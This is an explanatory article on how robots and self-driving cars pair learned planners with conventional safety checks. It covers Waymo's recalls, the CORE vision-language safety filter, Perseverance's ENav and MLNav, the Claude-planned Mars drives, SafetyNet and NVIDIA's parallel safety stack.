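NoMaD signalled arrival every time, but the robot ended up 8 metres from the goal on average, measured along the route. In an office corridor with a door every four metres, that would be two doors away. NaviBridger and CrossFormer also wandered, and travelled about 30 metres on a 20-metre route.

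The same robot did much better on the stairs, where GNM, ViNT and NoMaD declared arrival in all three of their runs and ended within a metre of the goal on average. False arrivals also happened on Bunker. In the snow, ViNT and NoMaD declared arrival in every run but stopped 10 metres or more from the goal on average.

The opposite error occurred when the researchers added blur or sun glare to the stored corridor images. GNM still brought the robot within about 60 centimetres of the goal on average, but signalled arrival in only three of six runs.

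Guerrier and colleagues suspect that four models failed at doorways because they share an encoder, the part of the network that condenses an image into numbers. But they also describe NaviBridger and CrossFormer as having different image encoders, and GNM's better result comes from only three runs, so the explanation remains a guess.

These results show that a robot with working collision avoidance can still stop far from its goal while its model signals success. They don't establish how many collisions Spot's controller prevented, because this was not a controlled comparison of robots with and without collision avoidance. Bunker and Spot never drove the same route, each model had only three to ten runs per route, and CrossFormer ran on just two of the five routes.

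The local planner can't detect this error, because it accepts any stop on free floor. Before unlocking the parcel compartment, the delivery robot needs separate evidence of where it is, such as a room number or a coded marker on the door frame. Comparing camera images again would be a weak check, since the two doorways would still look alike.

### Soft sand and flooded roads

In April 2009, NASA's Mars rover Spirit was driving backwards, dragging a broken front wheel, when it broke through a crust and got stuck in soft sand (*Tracks in, Path out?*, 2009, from JPL, the NASA laboratory that operated the rover). JPL's *Spirit Close to "Troy," Sol 1871* reports that a darker layer had covered the soft soil until the wheels broke through it. Several attempts to drive out made the rover sink deeper, and NASA later announced that Spirit would probably stay there permanently.

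The Mars rover Spirit got stuck in soft sand without hitting anything. An obstacle map built from distance measurements records the shape of the ground, but not whether the ground can carry a rover. Braking to a stop, the usual fallback manoeuvre, doesn't help either. A robot that stops in soft sand may never move again, even though it has satisfied every condition in the proofs.

A robot can detect soft or slippery ground by comparing how fast its wheels turn with how fast it actually moves. If the wheels turn at 1 metre per second and the camera measures a speed of 0.6 metres per second, the slip is 1 − 0.6/1, or 40%. But the robot can only measure slip once it is on the bad ground. To avoid that ground, it has to judge it by appearance, which usually requires a trained model.

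A non-geometric hazard can also invalidate the collision check. If a mopped floor halves the delivery robot's braking rate, its stopping distance from 1 metre per second grows from 0.7 to 1.2 metres. The local planner will then accept motions that end in a collision with an obstacle it has mapped correctly.

A vehicle can detect a hazard and still not stop for it. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop in this situation on higher-speed roads.

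The cause field in the filing is blank. The software may have misjudged the water's depth, lacked a rule that required a stop, or failed in some other way. Whatever the cause, slowing down was the wrong kind of response, because it gives a car more time to avoid an obstacle but doesn't make deep water passable.

On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that kept its cars away from places and weather in which they were likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. In May, however, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The interim limits applied to faster roads, so they may not have covered these streets.

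### Closed lanes and other rules of the road

The cones that close a motorway lane are far enough apart for a car to drive between them. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between such cones and entered lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) also lists six events in Phoenix in April, when cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

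Waymo says in the filing that the driving system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If the system didn't recognise the zone, no rule about construction zones could have taken effect. If it recognised the zone but gave other hazards priority, a strong enough reason could outweigh the closure, just as it can outweigh a collision penalty. Waymo again left the cause blank. The only component it listed was the driving system as a whole, and it didn't mention the validation layer that checks the cars' planned trajectories.

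Treating every closed lane like a wall would create another problem, because an empty closed lane may be the safest place to go if a lorry swerves towards the car. The software therefore needs to put avoiding an imminent crash first, respecting the closure second and saving time third. Waymo's update changed the priorities in this direction, improved recognition of construction zones and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. All the affected cars that could drive without a driver had the update by 29 June.

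The problem came back, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The state's regulator told CBS News that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the US and filed another recall, for which it was still working on a remedy.

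These incidents alone don't show whether the June update had any effect, because that would also require knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the closed-lane events behind the November recall, so a safety record based only on crashes would have missed them all.

Other rules guard against what might happen next. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or folded in its stop arm. The road beside a stopped bus may well be clear, but the rule exists because a child may run into the road. The Straits Times reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's update had failed, because most of the violations had occurred after the company said the update was in place.

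### Keep-out zones and written rules

The simplest way to make a collision check enforce a rule is to add a **keep-out zone** to the map. An engineer outlines the area, such as the server room, and the program marks every cell in it as occupied. The local planner then treats the zone like a wall. It adds the usual margin and accepts only motions whose fallback manoeuvre stays outside the zone, so the induction argument also covers it.

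A keep-out zone exists only on the map, so the robot's sensors can't confirm where it is. If the robot's position estimate is wrong by 50 centimetres, the robot can drive 50 centimetres into the zone while the program calculates that it is still outside. The engineer should therefore enlarge the zone by the largest expected position error.

Someone also has to know about a danger in advance to draw a zone around it. That is possible for a server room, and it was for the Phoenix ramps, whose closures were planned. Waymo's remedy included operational changes to identify such closures better. Nobody can draw a zone for a floor that a cleaner will mop at some point this afternoon. The flood restrictions had to cover times and places where water was likely, so they also ruled out many dry roads.

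A new zone can trap a robot already inside it, just as a margin that suddenly grows can. The program therefore needs an exception that lets the robot leave by a short route.

Written rules can express more than a zone. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, describe earlier systems in which a user types a rule such as "stay away from the kitchen" and software converts it into a region or cost on the map. Other systems use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. A rule that the delivery robot must clear the main corridor within 20 seconds of a fire alarm might look like this:

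G(alarm → F[0,20] ¬corridor)

G means "at every moment", F[0,20] means "at some moment in the next 20 seconds", and ¬ means "not". A program can check a plan against the formula automatically, but it checks only what the formula states, and this formula allows a robot that has left the corridor to go back in for up to 20 seconds at a time, even while the alarm is still sounding. The check also depends on a correct value for "alarm". A rule about school buses would similarly depend on whether the stop arm is out, which a car has to detect with its cameras.

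### CORE: rules inferred from the camera image

Ravichandran and colleagues built a system, CORE, that works out the rules while the robot is driving. Nobody gives it a map or a list of local dangers. In each cycle, it does the following:

1. A vision-language model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, receives the camera image. Its instructions explain general principles, for example that some objects make the area around them dangerous, but don't name particular objects such as wet-floor signs.
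2. The model writes a short justification and then lists safe and unsafe regions using four operators: ON, NEAR, AROUND and BETWEEN. For a wet-floor sign it should output AROUND(wet_floor_sign), and for a line of cones BETWEEN(cone).
3. A second trained network, SAM3, finds the named objects in the image. For AROUND, the program adds a border to the object's outline. For BETWEEN, it fills in the area that the objects enclose. It then removes all the unsafe regions from the safe ones.
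4. Depth readings place the regions on a grid of 20-centimetre cells. A cell counts as safe if at least half of the points observed in it were safe.
5. A control barrier function filter keeps the robot inside the safe cells and otherwise changes its commands as little as possible.

The filter limits the robot's speed towards the edge of the safe region to 0.25·h per second, where h is the distance to that edge. At 2 metres from a line of cones, the robot may approach at 0.5 metres per second, and at 0.4 metres, only at 0.1 metres per second. This assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. Ravichandran and colleagues leave systems that need a more detailed model of motion, such as fast cars, to future work.

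The AROUND border has a fixed width in pixels, so its width in metres grows with the distance to the object. The border is more than twice as wide at 7 metres as at 3.

### How well CORE worked

CORE was tested in 60 runs across a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of them, a simple waypoint follower headed for a goal that would break a rule, such as one behind a line of cones, within a metre of a working forklift, beside a wet-floor sign or across a lawn. In the other half, the goal was acceptable and the filter was not supposed to interfere.

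| Filter | Acceptable runs completed | Rule-breaking runs prevented |
|---|---|---|
| CORE with the correct rules supplied in advance | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Rules from a language model that never received an image | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The result in the last row is partly due to the test design, because the researchers chose dangers that obstacle avoidance doesn't cover. The third row is more informative. In it, general rules written before the run, such as avoiding hazard signs, worked only in the most obvious cases, so most of CORE's advantage comes from using the image.

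On a real Spot robot in a laboratory, CORE prevented 13 of 15 rule-breaking runs and completed 13 of 15 acceptable ones. The filter that only avoids obstacles again completed every acceptable run but prevented none of the rule-breaking ones.

All of CORE's failures, in simulation and on the real robot, came from the steps before the barrier function filter. In one simulated hospital run, a wet-floor sign was clearly visible, but the vision-language model listed only the floor, a bin and a table. The filter then correctly enforced a set of rules that left out the sign. On the real robot, most failures came from objects that the software misidentified or located incorrectly.

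### What CORE's guarantee depends on

Ravichandran and colleagues also give a probabilistic guarantee. Let r be the distance to the nearest unsafe region that CORE has not yet detected. The proof uses the quantity c/(r + ℓ), for positive constants c and ℓ. This quantity grows as the robot gets closer and reaches its maximum, c/ℓ, when the robot enters the region. If its average is at most 10% of the maximum, it can reach the maximum in at most 10% of cases. Ville's inequality extends this argument from a single moment to a whole run, provided the robot collects enough images as it moves.

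The number of images needed depends on how often the vision-language model detects a danger. Gemma correctly identified the unsafe regions in 85 of 100 test images from the same experimental set-up. The researchers lowered this rate to 75% to allow for the small sample, and calculated that at least 90% of runs would be safe if the robot received three answers from the model over 4 metres.

That result assumes the answers are independent. If each has a 25% chance of missing a sign, three independent answers all miss it 1.6% of the time. The published bound of 10% is more cautious. But a sign that is hard to recognise in one image is probably hard to recognise in the next. If the model either always or never recognises a particular sign, extra images don't help and the failure rate stays at 25%. The paper's appendix describes the independence assumption as "not conservative" and gives 75% as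 the guarantee without it. The main text says a third of the permitted risk is set aside for scenes the model can't handle, but the calculation in the appendix sets aside none.

Timing is another weak point. At its top speed of 0.35 metres per second, the robot takes 11.4 seconds to travel 4 metres. The calculation assumes 3 seconds per answer, which leaves time for three answers. But elsewhere the paper reports an average of more than 4 seconds per answer, which leaves time for only two.

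A faster robot would have even fewer chances to detect a wet-floor sign. CORE discards measurements closer than 3 metres or farther than 7. The delivery robot crosses that range in 4 seconds at 1 metre per second, but CORE takes about 5.1 seconds on average to turn an image into regions on the grid. The robot would have one chance to detect the sign, and would be 1.9 metres away when the result arrived.

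The robot avoided 28 of 30 dangers in simulation and 13 of 15 in the real world. Both results are consistent with a 90% guarantee, but samples this small would also be consistent with a much lower rate.

CORE's guarantee, like the proofs for a conventional collision check, holds for any planner above it, but it also depends on the trained model that supplies the rules. Correct identification of unsafe regions fell from 85% to 67% with the smaller 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and to 77% with the larger model when the written justification was removed. Changing the model, or even its instructions, therefore requires a new calibration.

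An engineer can limit the harm from a vision-language model's mistakes by keeping a conventional collision check beneath it and letting the model add forbidden regions but not remove obstacles. If the model misses a sign, the robot may drive across a wet floor, but it will still brake for a trolley. If the model reports a danger that isn't there, the robot takes a detour or stops.

The learned planner and the model that supplies the rules can also fail from the same cause if they share a camera. An engineer should therefore measure the detection rate on images from runs in which the learned planner chose a bad waypoint.

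## The design in use on Mars and on the road

NASA's Perseverance rover, on Mars since February 2021, is too far away for anyone on Earth to steer in real time. Human planners send it a series of waypoints, and a hand-written local planner on board steers between them. In December 2025, a language model chose the waypoints for two drives. On the road, Waymo and the chipmaker NVIDIA each combine a trained driving model with a separate safety system, but have disclosed much less than NASA about how their systems work.

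### How Perseverance chooses a path

The rover's local planner is called ENav, short for Enhanced Navigation, and the self-driving mode that uses it is called AutoNav. Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*, describe its cycle:

1. Stereo cameras photograph the ground. ENav calculates the positions of points in the images and averages their heights in each cell of a height map, which serves as the obstacle map.
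2. It measures the tilt and roughness of each patch of ground and converts them into a cost. The cost is infinite if the tilt is extreme or if the patch lies in a keep-out zone.
3. It generates 1,694 candidate paths, each about 6 metres long. A path starts with one of 14 turns on the spot (one of which is no turn at all), followed by two 3-metre arcs with 11 possible curvatures each. Perseverance can't steer while driving, so the curvature of each arc is fixed.
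4. It ranks the paths by driving time, the cost of the ground they cross and the estimated cost of getting from their ends to the goal.
5. It works down the ranking and applies a collision check called ACE, short for Approximate Clearance Evaluation, at intervals of 25 centimetres along each path.
6. The rover drives the first metre of the best path that passed, or makes the first 30 degrees of a turn, and the cycle starts again.

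ACE finds the lowest and highest ground in the area where each wheel could be, rather than calculating exactly where the wheel will rest. It uses these heights to bound the body's tilt, the suspension angles and the clearance under the rover's belly. If the worst case exceeds what the rover can tolerate, ACE gives the path an infinite cost, so ENav can't choose it.

Suppose the ground under the left wheel could be anywhere from 0 to 10 centimetres high, the ground under the right wheel from 20 to 35 centimetres, and the wheels are 2 metres apart. The rover will tilt sideways by between 3 and 10 degrees. If the limit is 8 degrees, the worst-case check rejects the path, even though the real tilt might well be 6. The check doesn't have to predict the exact position of every wheel, but it rejects some safe paths as a result.

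Braking is simple for the rover because it moves slowly enough to stop almost at once. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives an effective rate of 93 metres per hour in the standard self-driving mode, or about 2.6 centimetres per second.

By 11 December 2025, the rover had driven 42.3 kilometres, 75% of them in this mode. For another 23% it followed commands from Earth without checking for obstacles. (Maimone and colleagues also write that over 90% of the driving was autonomous, which doesn't match these totals.)

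The check has sometimes been too strict to be useful. When Perseverance landed, ENav rejected any slope steeper than 16 degrees. This limit caused few problems on the crater floor, but for two months in spring 2024 steeper slopes and denser rocks ruled out self-driving. Engineers adjusted limits such as the maximum tilt after simulations indicated that the changes wouldn't harm the rover's overall performance.

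ACE measures the shape of the ground, so it can't detect loose soil, which trapped the earlier rover Spirit. On the climb out of the crater, Perseverance came to a hill that looked like ground it had crossed before, but its wheels had very little grip and several drives stopped early. At another site, wheel slip exceeded 94%, and the team gave up on reaching the rocks there.

Perseverance measures slip with visual odometry, which calculates how far the rover has moved by comparing successive camera images. The method needs visible features on the ground, and one 75-metre stretch had so few that it accounted for 42% of the mission's visual odometry failures. For one drive there, the planners required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They relied on a design specification that the rover can still free itself after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress, and on earlier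 evidence that the ground was firm.

### A learned ranking above the same check

ACE takes 10 to 20 milliseconds per evaluation on the rover's processor. Checking all 1,694 paths would take over 22,000 evaluations and more than three minutes. If ENav hasn't found a path by the time the rover finishes its current manoeuvre, the rover has to stop and wait. This usually happens because the highest-ranked paths all fail the check.

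Abcouwer and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to improve the ranking, and the same group developed the idea further as MLNav. The network takes the height map and estimates the probability that ACE would reject the rover at each spot for each of eight headings. ENav adds these estimates to the path costs before sorting the paths, and ACE then checks the paths in the new order.

The training data came from 1,500 simulated terrains. On terrain maps not used in training, the network agreed with ACE about 95% of the time. That accuracy is good enough for ranking but far too low for a safety check. A 6-metre path needs 24 evaluations, and if each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 71% of paths would contain at least one error. With ACE in place, such errors waste time or lead to a worse route.

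*MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) compared several versions in a simulator that runs the rover's real navigation software. The rover had to reach a goal 80 metres away. The table covers the harder terrains, with slopes steeper than 15 degrees or rocks on more than 7% of the ground. In the rows marked "first pass", ENav takes the first path that passes ACE. In the other rows, it continues to about 275 evaluations and picks the best path found.

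| Version | Reached the goal | ACE evaluations per cycle | Cycles with more than 275 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 69.9% | 377 | 20% |
| Learned ranking | 72.5% | 283 | 7.1% |
| Original ranking, first pass | 69.0% | 216 | 19% |
| Learned ranking, first pass | 69.3% | 90 | 6.5% |
| Learned ranking, first pass, 4,050 paths | 73.9% | 142 | 10.3% |
| Learned ranking, first pass, arcs of mixed lengths | 78.8% | 317 | 12.6% |

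Two changes together reduce the number of evaluations from 377 to 90. Taking the first path that passes, which requires no learning, reduces it to 216, and the learned ranking reduces it to 90. The network therefore saves about 58% of the evaluations when both methods take the first path that passes.

The learned ranking didn't measurably improve the success rate by itself. Its lead over the original ranking was 2.6 percentage points without the first-pass rule and 0.3 with it, both within the margin of error of about three points. The 78.8% in the last row is a real improvement over the original software. However, the researchers didn't test the original ranking with the same mixed-length arcs, so the better choice of paths may explain much of the gain. The learned ranking did make this larger search practical, since the search still needed fewer evaluations than the original software.

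Abcouwer and colleagues also tried a hand-written formula that penalises steep ground where the wheels might go. With the first-pass rule, it needed 156 evaluations, but the success rate fell to 63.1%. The trained network needed fewer evaluations and succeeded more often. Extending the paths to 9 metres made the results worse even with the network, and only 59.9% of runs reached the goal. The researchers suggest that height measurements may be too inaccurate at that distance, and that the wheels may slip too much for such a long plan to be useful.

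In every version, runs failed only because the rover ran out of time or found no path, never because it violated a safety limit. This is what one would expect from the induction argument when the learned part can change only the order of the candidates. The results also show that safety does not guarantee progress, since the rover failed to arrive in roughly three of every ten difficult runs.

Daftry and colleagues then rebuilt the terrain of two real Perseverance drives from the rover's own images and ran both versions on it. MLNav reduced the number of evaluations per cycle from 284 to 42.7 on one drive and from 271 to 28.3 on the other. They call this a tenfold reduction, but that figure probably exaggerates the network's effect. The original software runs 275 evaluations even when it has already found a good path, which is close to its count on both drives, and the MLNav version had no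 such minimum. Both versions found a route to the goal, as the real rover had.

The time saved is also an estimate. At 12 milliseconds per evaluation, cutting the number of evaluations from 377 to 90 saves 3.4 seconds per cycle. The network took 0.125 seconds, but it ran on a graphics board that stood in for future space computers. Abcouwer and colleagues caution that the new ranking would save no time if computing it took as long as the evaluations it avoids.

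*Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) gives a planner like ENav information that a height map doesn't contain. The researchers projected Perseverance's wheel tracks onto images taken before the rover drove there, and trained a model to relate how the ground looks to the rover's mechanical response. Their planner combines the model's scores with the geometric cost map. In a test on Earth, a rover drove around boulders on mostly flat ground, so the test doesn't show whether the model can recognise soft sand in time.

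### The AI-planned drives of December 2025

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following waypoints from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), these were the first drives on another world planned by an AI. Human planners normally place the waypoints, up to 100 metres apart.

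Claude ran on Earth and planned a whole drive in advance. It used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first gave the model information from their years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised its own plan, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

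The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed the route themselves. Anthropic reports that they made only minor changes. In one place, images from the rover's cameras, which Claude hadn't received, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the human drivers split the route there into shorter segments.

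This change matters because it concerned sand, a danger that the onboard check handles badly.

People planned part of the drives, although JPL's announcement says the team created the route "without the input of human route planners". They made the change at the sand ripples, and NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* explains that human drivers chose the first stretch of the 10 December drive, using images from the rover. Anthropic's account of the corrections is also believable because the company reported them even though it would benefit from making Claude's part look larger.

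AutoNav was active during the 10 December drive. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* animates data from that drive and shows the rover repeatedly comparing possible paths across a height map it built on the way. The waypoints therefore served as goals for a local planner with its own obstacle map. NASA's map of the drive also includes keep-in zones, and AutoNav could choose paths only inside them. Rover operators normally set such zones, but NASA doesn't specify who set them for this drive.

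The animation doesn't cover 8 December. Anthropic describes AutoNav only in general terms, as the system that steers the rover around obstacles between waypoints. The totals that Maimone and colleagues published include both days but don't list them separately. NASA, JPL and Anthropic don't report how often ACE rejected a path on either drive, or how far AutoNav departed from Claude's route to avoid an obstacle.

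The two drives show that a general-purpose model can plan a usable route from orbital images, and that its waypoints work with a local planner designed for waypoints chosen by people. They don't test the two layers alone, because a simulation and a team of experts could have removed a bad waypoint before it reached Mars. Even without those checks, two successes would be weak evidence, because if each drive had a 50% chance of failing, both would still succeed a quarter of the time.

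The distances were well within what AutoNav could already do. In June 2025 the rover covered 411.7 metres in a day, 403 of them in its standard self-driving mode. The new part was that Claude supplied the waypoints. The main benefit is less work for people, and JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time they need to plan a route.

### SafetyNet, an early test on city streets

A car in traffic has a much harder version of the rover's task. It can't stop just anywhere, the obstacles move, and many of the rules don't concern obstacles. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) is one of the few detailed published descriptions of a learned planner with a hand-written check that controlled a real car among other traffic. The team worked at Level 5, a self-driving division owned by Toyota. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but no newer commercial system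 has an equally complete published description.

The learned planner was a neural network that imitated human drivers. It was trained on 300 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. It took in a list of nearby vehicles and people with their recent movements, a detailed map, the traffic lights and the intended route, and produced a trajectory for the next few seconds.

A second program, called the fallback layer, then tested the trajectory in three ways:

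- **Physical limits.** The acceleration, the curvature and the rate at which they change must stay within bounds measured on a real vehicle.
- **Traffic rules.** The car must not run a red light or a stop sign, take another driver's right of way, or leave the drivable surface.
- **Collisions.** The car must not overlap with the predicted position of any other road user, and must keep a minimum distance in both space and time.

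If the trajectory passed, the car followed it. Otherwise the program generated simple alternatives along the lane for keeping a steady speed, keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead or making an emergency stop. It applied the same tests to each and chose the one closest to the original trajectory.

Vitelli and colleagues compared the planner with and without this layer in simulation, using 80 hours of recorded driving that the network hadn't trained on. The other road users could brake to avoid the car but otherwise kept to their recorded paths.

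| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned planner alone | With the fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving too slowly | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer removed 95% of the collisions but caused 29.5% more cases in which the car fell well behind the human driver in the recording. Networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving collided far more often on their own, but the layer brought their collision rates close to zero too. As with the quadruped filter and its naive planner, most of the protection came from the check rather than the quality of the planner.

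The remaining 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles amount to one every 217 miles, which would be unacceptable on a real road. Some have a clear cause in the design, because the collision test used the predicted positions of other vehicles and didn't fully allow for prediction errors. In one simulated failure, the car was already close to the center line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and no fallback trajectory left a comfortable gap.

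The induction argument would require a stored manoeuvre that stays safe whatever the other vehicle does within stated limits. Vitelli and colleagues don't store one, and they give no rule for what to do when every alternative fails the tests. Their layer enforces sensible rules but doesn't guarantee that the car can avoid a collision later.

Both programs also received their information about other road users from the same perception system. If that system missed a cyclist, the cyclist would be absent from the input to both the learned planner and the collision test. No rule in the fallback layer could prevent this common-cause failure.

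The team then drove the system for more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The car merged, gave way to pedestrians and passed parked cars. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time, so the learned planner did most of the driving but regularly needed correction. The distance was too short to measure safety. Even at the simulated rate of one collision every 217 miles, a car would have about an even chance of covering 150 miles without one, and the safety drivers could also intervene.

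### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo uses a similar arrangement on a far larger scale, described in its December 2025 *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. One part of the trained model combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is burning beside the road, for example, the vision-language model can signal that the car should take a different route or turn around, even though its lane is clear. Another network uses the output of both parts to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories for the car.

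A separate layer on board then verifies these trajectories. Besides the internal numbers that its parts exchange, the model produces an explicit description of the scene, with objects, their properties and the road layout, so that another program can test a trajectory against it.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the layer in more detail. The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and is supposed to act as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. But Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI among its techniques.

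Waymo's layer is therefore not a purely conventional check like ACE, but Waymo doesn't explain which parts of it are learned. A trained model might estimate whether another driver will give way, and a fixed rule might then reject any trajectory that leaves too little room. An engineer could test that rule line by line but would have to measure the accuracy of the estimate. If a trained model makes the final decision instead, nobody could rely on the proofs for conventional filters.

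Waymo calls the layer independent but doesn't disclose whether it has its own sensors, object detection or computer. In the December description, the network that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the layer relies on these signals, or on the same list of objects, one error in the model could both create a bad trajectory and hide the reason for rejecting it.

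Other missing information would help engineers judge the design:

- what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory, and whether it always has a safe manoeuvre ready
- how often the layer intervenes, and how many of these interventions are unnecessary
- how many dangerous trajectories the layer lets through
- what assumptions it makes about other road users, such as how hard they might brake

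In the incidents that led to Waymo's recalls, its cars carried out some trajectories that a check on traffic rules should have stopped, such as driving into closed motorway lanes. The incidents do not show why the validation layer accepted those trajectories.

Waymo's crash record can't fill these gaps. In December 2025 the company reported more than 100 million driverless miles and less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers have. These figures cover the whole service, which also depends on three kinds of sensor, detailed maps, the driving model's quality, extensive simulation and decisions about where and when to drive. A very good planner with a useless check could produce the same record as a mediocre planner with an excellent check. Separating their effects would require a comparison with the check switched off, which Waymo could run in simulation but hasn't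 published in either account.

### NVIDIA's parallel stack

NVIDIA's driving software, DRIVE AV, runs a conventional system alongside a trained one. When the software debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA described an end-to-end system for the main driving task and a "parallel classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and guardrails. A stack here is a complete set of programs from sensing to control. NVIDIA says the second stack's perception and planning are safety-certified.

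This could be a stronger design than SafetyNet's in one respect, because a conventional stack with its own perception might detect a cyclist that the trained model has missed. NVIDIA claims redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, but that doesn't establish how separate the two stacks are. They could still share cameras, for example.

The most important detail is how the car chooses between the stacks. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports, from a demonstration with NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq, that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, usually the AI's. This brief second-hand account is consistent with two very different designs.

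In one design, the conventional stack first rejects every unsafe path, and the car then chooses the most comfortable of the rest. This keeps the veto that the safety argument depends on. In the other, the car adds up scores for safety and comfort and takes the path with the best total, so it could choose a riskier path if that path is smooth enough. The delivery robot that drove into a trolley to get closer to a distant waypoint had the same weakness.

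RoboHorizon also reports that the whole system in the demonstration ran on a single chip, without lidar. If so, a fault in the chip could stop both stacks at once, and glare could affect both if they rely on cameras. NVIDIA offers redundant hardware and several kinds of sensor in its wider vehicle platform. The CLA received a top safety rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, but that rating covers the whole car and doesn't measure the second stack's contribution.

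### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Waymo published its August 2026 account partly to argue against end-to-end networks. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies developing them. If such a network is right often enough, a car may need fewer hand-written parts, and a newer company may not need the many years of work Waymo has put into its system.

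Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, or make confident errors. A chatbot user can ask again after such an error, but a car's action can't be undone. Thirumalai also said that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they didn't meet its safety standard at its operating scale. Waymo adds that such systems' decisions are hard to understand, and that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness to drive without help.

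There is also a good case for using a learned planner, and Vitelli and colleagues made part of it. In a conventional planner, engineers have to add or adjust rules for each new kind of situation, which is expensive and works poorly when a company expands to new cities. A learned planner can improve with more data. Their results only partly support this, because more training data made the driving smoother and safer overall but reduced collisions slowly.

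An end-to-end network also avoids losing information between its parts. A conventional system might reduce a pedestrian to a box with a position and speed, and discard the glance over the shoulder that suggests the person is about to cross. A network that learns the whole task can use that glance without an engineer having to define it.

Waymo accepts much of this reasoning. It has replaced many small specialised programs with a few large models, passes learned information between them and trains them together from end to end. The remaining disagreement is about whether the model must also produce a description of the scene that another program can check, and whether a separate layer must be able to reject the model's output. A company that uses a single end-to-end network for driving could still add such a layer, as NVIDIA's design illustrates.

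The companies also disagree about sensors. Axios describes Tesla's approach as relying on cameras alone, while Waymo reports that its models perceived the surroundings far better with cameras, lidar and radar together. The choice affects the collision check as well as the driving model, because without a second kind of sensor the check has to rely on the same images as the planner.

The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Waymo's crash record strongly supports its complete system, but it doesn't show that a pure end-to-end system would do worse. The internal tests that Thirumalai mentioned would be the best evidence for that, but Waymo hasn't released figures from them with its argument. The Axios article reports the rivals' claim that their networks can reason like people, but gives no crash rates or test results for them. It also notes that rapid progress in AI could still prove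 the rivals right.

Both sides have money at stake. Strict requirements for separate checks, several kinds of sensor and long driving experience would favour Waymo, which already has all three. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi would benefit if regulators and the public accepted that a better model can replace some of them.

A check also becomes less valuable as the planner improves. In the SafetyNet simulations, the fallback layer prevented about 87 collisions per 1,000 miles and caused 63 additional cases of slow driving, which is an easy trade to accept. Suppose a newer planner collides only once in 100,000 miles. Even a perfect check could prevent only one collision in that distance, and if it were as cautious as SafetyNet's, it would cause about 6,300 cases of slow driving. A company with such a planner might reasonably want a check that intervenes much less often.

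A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would still have 20 collisions a week with that planner and no check. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week, so it has reason to care about errors that a small test fleet would almost never encounter. To measure the tradeoff for its own cars, each company could run its planner through the same simulated traffic with and without the check, as Vitelli and colleagues did, and publish the collisions and unnecessary interventions from both.
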